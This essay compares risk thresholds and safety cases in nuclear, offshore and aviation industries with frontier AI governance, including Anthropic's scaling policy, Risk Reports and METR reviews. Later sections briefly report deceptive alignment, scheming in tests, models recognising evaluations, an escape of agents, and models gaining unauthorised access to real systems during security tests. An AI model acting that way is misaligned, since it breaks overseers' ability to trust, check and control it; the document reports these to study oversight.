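Most criteria start from risks that people already live with. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, made such comparisons systematic in 1969. He estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those that others impose on them. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death per person, which he considered normal for "routine living". His design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone (quoted in Khlaaf and West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*).

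The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed similar reasoning in 1986. Under its safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face. One goal covers accidental deaths among people within a mile of the plant, and the other covers cancer deaths within ten miles. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal limits the added risk to about 5 in 10 million a year. The limit for cancer deaths is about 2 in a million a year.

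Calculating deaths around a plant requires many assumptions about weather and evacuation, so the commission's staff usually check two simpler figures. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000. A plant that misses one of these goals need not close. If core damage happened exactly once in 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect two accidents with a melted core in the world's 20,000 reactor-years so far. There have been three, but at that rate three or more would happen by chance about one time in three, so we can't tell from the record whether reactors meet the goal.

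Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its figures in 1988, after the inspector at a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor asked for guidelines that the public could debate. It divides individual risk into three bands:

- A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable in all but exceptional cases. The first figure was about the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted, and the second was close to the average risk of dying on the roads.
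- A risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.
- A risk between these levels is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

American oil refineries arrived at a similar figure without a national rule. In the essay published by MIRI, a former ExxonMobil engineer estimates that a well-run refinery accepts, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death from any single source. Managers may tolerate a somewhat higher risk while they arrange repairs, but they may shut down the whole plant if the risk is much higher.

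Aviation regulators limit the probability of failures rather than deaths, and the limit is stricter for more serious failures. For each flying hour, the guidance allows a probability of one in a billion for catastrophic failures, one in 10 million for failures that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for those that mainly add to the crew's work or cause discomfort. Regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable engineers think it is. This rule gives some protection if the estimated probabilities are wrong.

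NASA accepts much more risk. For commercial flights to the International Space Station, its limit is a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, about a third of the risk on the last shuttle flights. The astronauts are volunteers who know the danger, and no rocket yet built could meet an airliner's standard. Before SpaceX's Dragon capsule first carried a crew in 2020, NASA estimated the risk at 1 in 276. That met the limit by about 2%, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

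### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, employers must do more than meet a limit. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires them to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase the courts had interpreted in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The judges held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

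Suppose a guard on a machine would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 50 workers from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over 20 years it would prevent 0.1 deaths on average. If the employer values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. If the guard cost £500,000, it would fail a simple comparison of costs and benefits. But at the Sizewell inquiry, HSE suggested that spending should go up to three times the benefit for workers, and up to ten times for members of the public at high risk. At three times the benefit, the employer would have to spend up to £600,000, so it would have to buy the guard.

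The law sets no exact factor, and an employer can use selective accounting to make many precautions look expensive. However, the employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The duty can also be applied without a reliable probability, because inspectors first ask whether the employer has followed good practice in the industry. That is little help with a technology too new to have any good practice.

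American nuclear regulation has a similar principle for radiation, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). It is used with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer, so lowering the dose always lowers the risk. Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies' demand for electricity has pressured regulators to reconsider both, and point to a White House order of May 2025 on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They object that nobody has a well-tested replacement for either. Supporters of reform reply that the present rules make operators spend heavily to avoid tiny doses whose harm nobody has been able to measure, and that expensive nuclear power can lead to more deaths from burning coal.

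### Why larger disasters must be rarer

A limit on individual risk doesn't reflect how many people could die in a single accident. Regulators therefore use frequency-fatality curves, which show how often an activity causes accidents with at least a given number of deaths. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the activity's curve must stay below it.

In 2001, HSE set a limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, judging the risk intolerable if the chance of one is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this figure on the refineries and gas stores at Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Analysts usually extend the limit to other death tolls by requiring an accident with ten times as many deaths to be ten times as rare. A stricter Dutch guideline for hazardous plants requires such an accident to be a hundred times as rare. For an accident with N deaths, the yearly limit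 is 0.01/N under the extended HSE rule and 0.001/N² under the Dutch guideline.

| Deaths in one accident | British line: at most 1 year in | Dutch guideline: at most 1 year in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 million | 100 million | 1,000 trillion |
| 8 billion | 800 billion | 64 billion trillion |

The last two rows extend the formulas further than either regulator intended. Under the British line, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as about as bad as 100 accidents with ten deaths each. Under the Dutch line, it counts as much worse, on the grounds that a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community and end public trust in an industry.

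Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander pointed out in 1997 that such lines can give odd results even at ordinary scales. Suppose one plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people once in 9,000 years. It fails the British test. Another plant can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, each just as often as the line allows. It passes, but its accidents would kill about 0.075 people a year on average, nearly seven times as many as the first plant's 0.011. An assessor should therefore look at the average number of deaths as well as the line.

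The argument about AI concerns the bottom row. The sceptics in the eight-week debate on AI risk, who considered the danger remote, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, or about 1 in 65,000 a year if spread evenly. If the catastrophe killed everyone, even that estimate would be roughly 12 million times the annual probability that the extended British line allows.

Those who would extend the line reply that this is why the risk is unacceptable. A society that refuses a 1 in 5,000 chance of 50 deaths can't consistently accept a larger chance of billions of deaths. Many philosophers would make the line steeper for human extinction, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

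The case against this limit is partly practical. HSE took its figure from one industrial area with a few large plants, and it is not obvious that a technology used worldwide should count as one site. Nobody could show that a risk was below 1 in 800 billion, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis would be far greater. The limit also does not account for disasters that the technology might prevent, such as a pandemic, and it could rule out almost any activity for which someone can describe a route to global catastrophe. For disasters on that scale, an assessor would do better to ask what physically prevents the event, and how many separate things would have to be wrong for it to happen, than to compare two numbers that nobody can verify.

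### Testing the water plant against a limit

The water plant's risks are small enough to compare with a numerical limit. Suppose the utility decides that the town may drink over-chlorinated water no more than once in 10,000 years on average, or 0.0001 times a year. The limit applies to every such event, whether or not anybody dies.

| Calculation | Harm per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers treated as independent | 0.00001 | Passes, at a tenth of the limit |
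| Shared database included | 0.00026 | Fails, at 2.6 times the limit |
| Sensor separated from the agent's data | 0.000035 | Passes, at about a third of the limit |

The first two rows describe the same plant. An analyst who overlooked the shared database would have approved it, with a comfortable margin.

To repair the plant, the engineers wire the downstream sensor straight to the shut-off valve. Some shared causes remain, such as a power cut or a technician who sets both sensors wrongly. The engineers estimate that the operator and the valve now fail together in 0.5% of the overdoses that get past the pump limit, down from 5%. The frequency of harm is then

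0.5 × 1/100 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 1/10 × 1/50) ≈ 0.000035 a year,

or about once in 29,000 years.

The 0.5% for shared failures is a judgement, so the engineers should check how wrong it could be without changing the result. The plant would still pass at 1.8%. The rate of wrong commands is also uncertain. Before the repair, its range of 0.1 to 1 a year gave results on both sides of the limit. After the repair, the same range gives results of 0.000007 to 0.00007, all of which pass. The decision therefore depends less on the rate of wrong commands, which is the number the engineers know least about.

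Even if the plant meets the limit, under the British duty the utility should also wire the operator's alarm to an uncorrected sensor if that costs a few hundred pounds. The utility also has to decide whether the limit applies to each plant or to all of them together. If 1,000 plants used the same agent, each could meet the limit, but together they would have an accident about once in 29 years. A faulty update could affect many of them in the same week. Aviation regulators, who limit risk per flying hour, have the same problem when traffic grows, but an AI model can spread much faster than a new airliner.

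### Thresholds on capability and thresholds on risk

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists these thresholds first among their shared features. A company might, for example, set one at the point where a model could help a person with little training make a biological weapon. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability of such an attack or the expected number of deaths from it.

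Capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk thresholds because a company can test a model's capabilities before releasing it. To estimate the risk, it would also have to know how many people want to carry out an attack, what else they need and how well society can defend itself. But a model's capability may be a poor guide to its risk. At the water plant, separating the sensor cut the risk to about a seventh of what it had been, although the agent was as capable as before.

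In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest using both risk and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities could push risk above that level. It would base its everyday decisions mainly on those capabilities, because the three consider current risk estimates too unreliable to decide a release directly. Nuclear regulators similarly use core damage as a stand-in for deaths, but nuclear analysts can calculate, at least roughly, how core damage leads to deaths.

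Some companies have moved towards judging the risk that remains after safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company starts with critical capability levels, assesses the inherent risk, reduces it, assesses the residual risk and decides whether to accept it. OpenAI defines the severe harm it wants to prevent as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). That definition specifies how severe the harm is but not how unlikely it must be.

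A third approach is to ban some things outright. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of "red lines" for AI to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, under which certain risks are intolerable however well they are managed. A ban doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability, but the people drafting it must describe what it forbids precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it.

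### What laws and proposals require

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to demanding a risk criterion. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must say in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, usually by defining measurable tiers of model capability. They must explain why those tiers are suitable, allow a margin for error, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes a related duty to apply safeguards throughout a model's life to keep the risks acceptable. The code contains no figure for "acceptable", so two companies could follow it and tolerate very different risks. It also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that experts do not agree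 on what that is.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and the model's role in it. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

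HSE's criterion for Canvey Island also uses 50 deaths, and adds a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California instead requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and lets them decide how much to accept. Anthropic has proposed a federal bill with the same scale of harm, 50 deaths or $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

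Congress has considered other wordings. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the bill would define. A level of mitigation differs from a level of risk, since a developer could install every safeguard on a list and still leave a large danger. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes senators discussing a "duty of care" in September 2026, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembles the British duty, which also needs no numerical limit, but British inspectors can compare an employer with decades of established practice.

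*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in Washington in November, borrows directly from nuclear safety. It is a short outline with no named author, bill number or legal force. Under it, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and several defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models and check the safeguards as the models were built.

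The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an uncontrolled release could reach: beyond the site, across the site or only close by. The category depends mainly on how much radioactive material is present, and analysts assign it before taking safeguards into account. This order is sensible because it prevents operators from escaping strict rules by promising that their safeguards will work. An AI model's hazard is harder to measure than a quantity of plutonium. Estimates depend on tests that the model may detect, and the hazard can rise after the inspection if someone gives the model new tools. A hazard scale determines how strong the safeguards must be, but not how much risk may remain once they are in place.

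### Who should set the limit

In most dangerous industries, the government decides how much risk is acceptable. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that public agencies in those four industries commonly set the acceptable level of risk after weighing risks against benefits. Developers must then show that their products meet it. AI companies have largely governed themselves.

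Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, argue that companies have used this gap to loosen standards that society had already settled. They rely on Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts only measure a risk, and elected institutions decide whether to accept it. They argue that the United States kept to this during the Cold War despite a real nuclear arms race, while AI companies now invoke a race with China to justify deciding for themselves and have changed the meaning of terms such as "safety case". They add that unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure would weaken the country it was supposed to protect.

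Their case is most convincing where AI is added to a system that already has a limit on risk. The military standard MIL-STD-882 defines acceptable risk for American weapons, and adding a language model to a weapon is no reason to relax it. They also reject the argument that an AI system is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than an average person. AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so the barriers that catch human mistakes may not catch its mistakes.

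The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, which have no settled standard to loosen. The history was also less democratic than Khlaaf and West suggest. Engineers and regulators worked out aviation's one-in-a-billion figure among themselves, and until 1975 one agency both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. Khlaaf and West, following Starr, associate a preference for societal over individual risk with autocracies, but Britain and the Netherlands both openly adopted societal risk criteria.

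One counterargument is that a limit based only on harm ignores benefits. Such a limit would have kept many useful medicines off the market, and delay can kill people too. Suppose waiting a year for better safeguards would cause 100,000 deaths by delaying medical advances, but would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by 0.01 percentage points. The expected deaths are then equal, and anyone who thinks waiting would reduce the risk by less than that should prefer to go ahead. But both numbers are guesses, and the developer, who profits from an early release, is badly placed to choose them. Many of the people at risk would also have had no say and might never receive the benefits.

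Another argument is that if a competitor with lower standards will build the technology anyway, a country that holds back may suffer the same disaster and lose its influence over how the technology develops. Laffin (2026) takes a bleak version of this position in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, arguing that regulating AI would need a shared morality that Americans no longer have, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that the catastrophes are small. If people can't agree on a limit on risk, a slow and divided government may well set a bad one.

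Whether this justifies more risk depends on how the rival would react. Holding back achieves little if the rival carries on anyway, but speeding up can make the rival speed up too, which increases the danger to both. Each side can also use the same argument about the other to justify taking more risk.

Even people who want the government to decide disagree about which level of government should. In a letter to the Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", and for states to keep the right to go further. The House draft would restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in AI regulation, and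 the first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

Whoever sets the limit, people who would accept more risk to stay ahead of a rival should say how much more. Otherwise, they could justify almost any danger by saying that a rival seems worse. Arthur Compton reportedly set a numerical limit of about three in a million on the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even though the country was at war and he believed that Germany might build the bomb first.

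## Making the case that a system is safe, and having it checked

Once someone has set a limit on risk, the developer has to show that the system meets it. In Britain, operators in nuclear power, offshore oil and several other industries do this with an argument called a safety case, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. AI companies have started to publish documents with a similar purpose, but they mostly choose their own reviewers and set the terms of the review.

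### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a top claim about the whole system. Its writers set the context by specifying the system, where people will use it and what they count as safe. They then divide the top claim into smaller, checkable claims and explain why the top claim follows from them. Evidence such as tests, calculations and inspection records supports the smallest claims.

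For the invented water plant, after the repair to its wiring, part of the safety case might read:

- Top claim: the town will drink over-chlorinated water no more than once in 10,000 years on average.
- Context: this plant, the current version of the AI agent, and a downstream sensor wired straight to the shut-off valve.
- Argument: an overdose reaches the town only if the agent orders it and all three barriers fail, so the engineers can combine the rates below.
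- Claim 1: the agent orders a dangerous overdose at most once a year. Evidence: records of a trial.
- Claim 2: the pump limit stops 99 of every 100 such orders. Evidence: tests at midday and night-time flows.
- Claim 3: a shared cause defeats both the operator and the valve in at most 0.5% of the remaining overdoses. Otherwise they fail independently, the operator 1 time in 10 and the valve 1 time in 50. Evidence: wiring drawings, staff drills, and a test in which engineers put false readings in the database and the valve still closes.

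With these figures, harm occurs at most 0.00007 times a year, which is within the limit of 0.0001. A reviewer would look for reasons to doubt the claims. The 0.5% is the engineers' judgement. If the true figure were 1%, harm could occur 0.00012 times a year, and the top claim would no longer follow. The engineers would have to find better evidence or add another barrier. They should also record any doubt they can't remove, and who decided to accept it.

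The explanation of why the evidence supports the claim matters as much as the evidence itself. A hundred successful valve tests at noon support the claim only if someone can explain why the valve would work as well at night. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for claims, context, reasoning and evidence, and marks claims that still lack support. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

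### From design to retirement

Engineers should start the safety case while they can still change the design cheaply. At the water plant, anyone writing claim 3 before construction would have had to check where the alarm and the valve got their readings, and would have found the shared database. An author who starts after construction has a strong reason to defend the plant as it is.

The case also has to change when the system does. If the developer updates the agent, the trial records no longer describe the version running the plant, so claim 1 loses its evidence. A new shift pattern could weaken the figure for the operator. Engineers keep a hazard log, a list of hazards and the action taken on each, and revise the argument when an entry changes. They continue until the plant has closed and all the chlorine has been safely removed.

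### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

In June 1988, a government inspector visited the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and found little wrong. On 6 July, workers there started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked past the temporary cover and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha, and the oil fed the fire.

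Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that inspections against detailed rules had not made operators think through their own hazards. He recommended that every operator write a safety case, mainly to satisfy itself that its platform was safe. Regulations that took effect in 1993 required one for each British installation. Railways and the armed forces also adopted safety cases in the 1990s.

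One of the military cases covered the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably touched a very hot air pipe beside one of the tanks. The designers had created this danger decades earlier. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case the year before the accident, in which they listed a fire in that part of the aircraft as a hazard and judged it tolerable.

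Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the loss, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and its customer had not understood this. He traced the poor work to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years. The safety case was meant to test this belief, but people treated it as paperwork to confirm that the aircraft was safe. He suggested renaming the document a "risk case" to draw attention to what could go wrong, but the ministry kept the old name.

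Direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is scarce. No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 33 years since the regulations took effect, but this could be luck. The industry had only one such disaster in its first 23 years or so, and at that rate, the chance of 33 years without another would be about one in four. After the fire, operators also fitted emergency shut-off valves and improved their maintenance permits, and a new regulator took over. These changes could also have made platforms safer. Australia already required offshore safety cases in 2009, when the Montara oil well blew out and leaked for ten weeks.

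Leveson has warned that people who must argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The Nimrod team seems to have done that. A safety case lays out the reasoning so that critics can challenge it, but someone must have the motivation, time and information to do so.

### The first AI safety cases and their critics

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that AI developers write safety cases. They described four kinds of argument a developer could make: that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Marie Buhl and colleagues published a similar proposal in October, and Britain's AI Security Institute began a research programme on the subject that year. The simplest argument is inability, which relies on tests where people try to get the model to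 do something dangerous and it fails. It stops working once the model is capable enough to succeed.

Feakins and colleagues think these researchers borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. An aero engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks on those decisions. In their view, AI safety cases rely too heavily on the final test. Developers finish a model, look for dangerous behaviour, find none and conclude that they can release it. For example, Clymer and colleagues concentrate on a limited "deployment window" and say much less about earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data.

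They also found gaps in the arguments themselves. In one template for cyberattack risk, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. Researchers at the AI Security Institute implied that arguments about an organisation's culture matter mainly for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues disagree, because they think a careful organisation is even more necessary when a model is powerful and nobody fully understands it.

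The AI researchers have partial answers. Clymer and colleagues noted that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training, and later proposals include some steps during development. Developers also have a technical reason to rely on tests. Nobody can calculate a model's behaviour from its training data the way an engineer can calculate a turbine blade's strength from its shape and material. A record of careful training decisions is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than design records are for an engine. But tests are also weak evidence if a model can recognise them, so a developer needs both tests and training records.

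Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that safety cases lead people to reason badly, and recommended that companies publish reports on risk instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk from the start of development. This answers Greenblatt's objection only if the people who gather the evidence are free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

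One paper reworks the AI safety case around two dangers. The first is that a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each danger, the paper sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for every control.

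For weapons, the reasoning begins with the training data, which is too large for a developer to remove every dangerous fact, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

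Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research as evidence that such training can help. The experiment reduced "scheming" in test scenarios from over 10% to under 1%, but the experimenters could not rule out that the models behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. The reworked example shows where design decisions belong in the argument, but its evidence comes from studies of several models, so it can't show that any one of them is safe. Its top claim, that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, also lacks a probability limit like the one at the water plant.

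### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company with such a policy, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same capabilities.

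Version 3, of 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety, but stops short of committing Anthropic to make one regardless of what its competitors do.

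The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, commits the company to maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also keeps a duty to delay if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In a close race, it promises only to consider a pause seriously.

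The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but decided that honesty about the limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. They remain concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In October 2026, for instance, it recorded that it had met one of its own safety goals early, after it ran a test comparing its automated search for weaknesses with its programme of rewards for outsiders who find them. Anthropic describes the comparison in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

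Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. The delay was to last six weeks, but chief executive Dario Amodei said it could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This shows that a company can delay a release after dropping a general promise to do so, but without that promise outsiders have less to hold it to if it decides not to delay next time.

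### What the Risk Reports claim

Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models and safeguards as a whole, including some models that only its staff use, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. The first *Risk Report* (2026), for February, rated both the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and the risk of their helping with known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from new types of weapons low but with substantial uncertainty.

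*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by a security blogger at ai.rud.is, traces the changes in the 186-page report. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known types of weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in the filters that block dangerous requests. It now rates the risk from automated research as "low", with less confidence than before because models have mastered the best tests. These ratings are words, so nobody can compare them with a numerical limit.

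Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its reasoning on misalignment much like a safety case, with eight main claims and several sub-claims. The most important claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive fault in its behaviour that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. The review of training partly addresses the criticism that AI safety cases ignore design choices.

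The overall rating depends heavily on that claim. If such a fault did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The fault might also distort the evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but isn't independent, because the assessment is about Claude.

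### What outside reviewers saw and disputed

METR, the non-profit that investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since a trial run in 2025. The report from that trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was published with METR's review and one by Anthropic's own staff. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it reviewed the automated research section of the February Risk Report. Both times, METR wrote a second review covering changes Anthropic planned to make. A reviewer who sees a draft can therefore get it improved, but an outsider can't easily tell how much of the change the reviewer caused.

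Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It can also ask for reviews voluntarily, as it has with METR. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, can demand a review too, but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

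Reviewers have had very different levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

The main dispute is over how much AI has accelerated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare, so a delay in recognising that it has been crossed matters even while the risk is low.

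For that review, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, most of which readers can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

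Outside review can also lead a company to find problems it missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth while gathering records to share with METR. The company's own search had skipped those records.

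### How another developer does it

Google DeepMind attaches its safety cases to particular models. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a critical capability level, a company body must judge the safety case adequate before general release. This is closer to the older industries' practice than a periodic report, because the safety argument has to come before the release decision. But the review is internal, and the framework doesn't require the company to publish the full case. Williams and Freund compared companies in March 2026 and found that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in the structured way Anthropic does.

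METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a joint pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger that AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. METR stated that, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A shared exercise makes it harder for one company to look safe by choosing easier questions, but this one covered only a single month and one type of risk.

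### What independent checking requires

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors check AI companies somewhat as accountants check companies' finances. The auditors would see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. They would examine the whole company, because a well-tested model can still cause harm if someone steals it or managers ignore warnings.

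How much an audit proves depends on what the auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technology or organisation to reach the third or fourth level.

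Deep access might require letting auditors study a model's internal workings, training records and computing use, read minutes of safety decisions and interview staff. Auditors should also choose their own tests, since a company that chooses them can avoid its weak points. Congressional auditors had comparable freedom when they read the nuclear navy's original fault reports. AI companies have legitimate reasons to protect some of this material, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive parts on company premises.

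Independence is harder to arrange, because a company that pays its auditor can replace one who is too critical. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Some of them work for organisations, including METR, that evaluate AI and would gain influence and work from the proposal. Its details therefore deserve close examination, but the conflict of interest created when companies pay their own auditors is real.

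Audit results should also expire. If a company changes a model, its software or its safeguards, an earlier conclusion may no longer hold, as with the trial records at the water plant. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding remains valid, monitor fast-changing systems automatically, and audit again after a major release or a serious incident.

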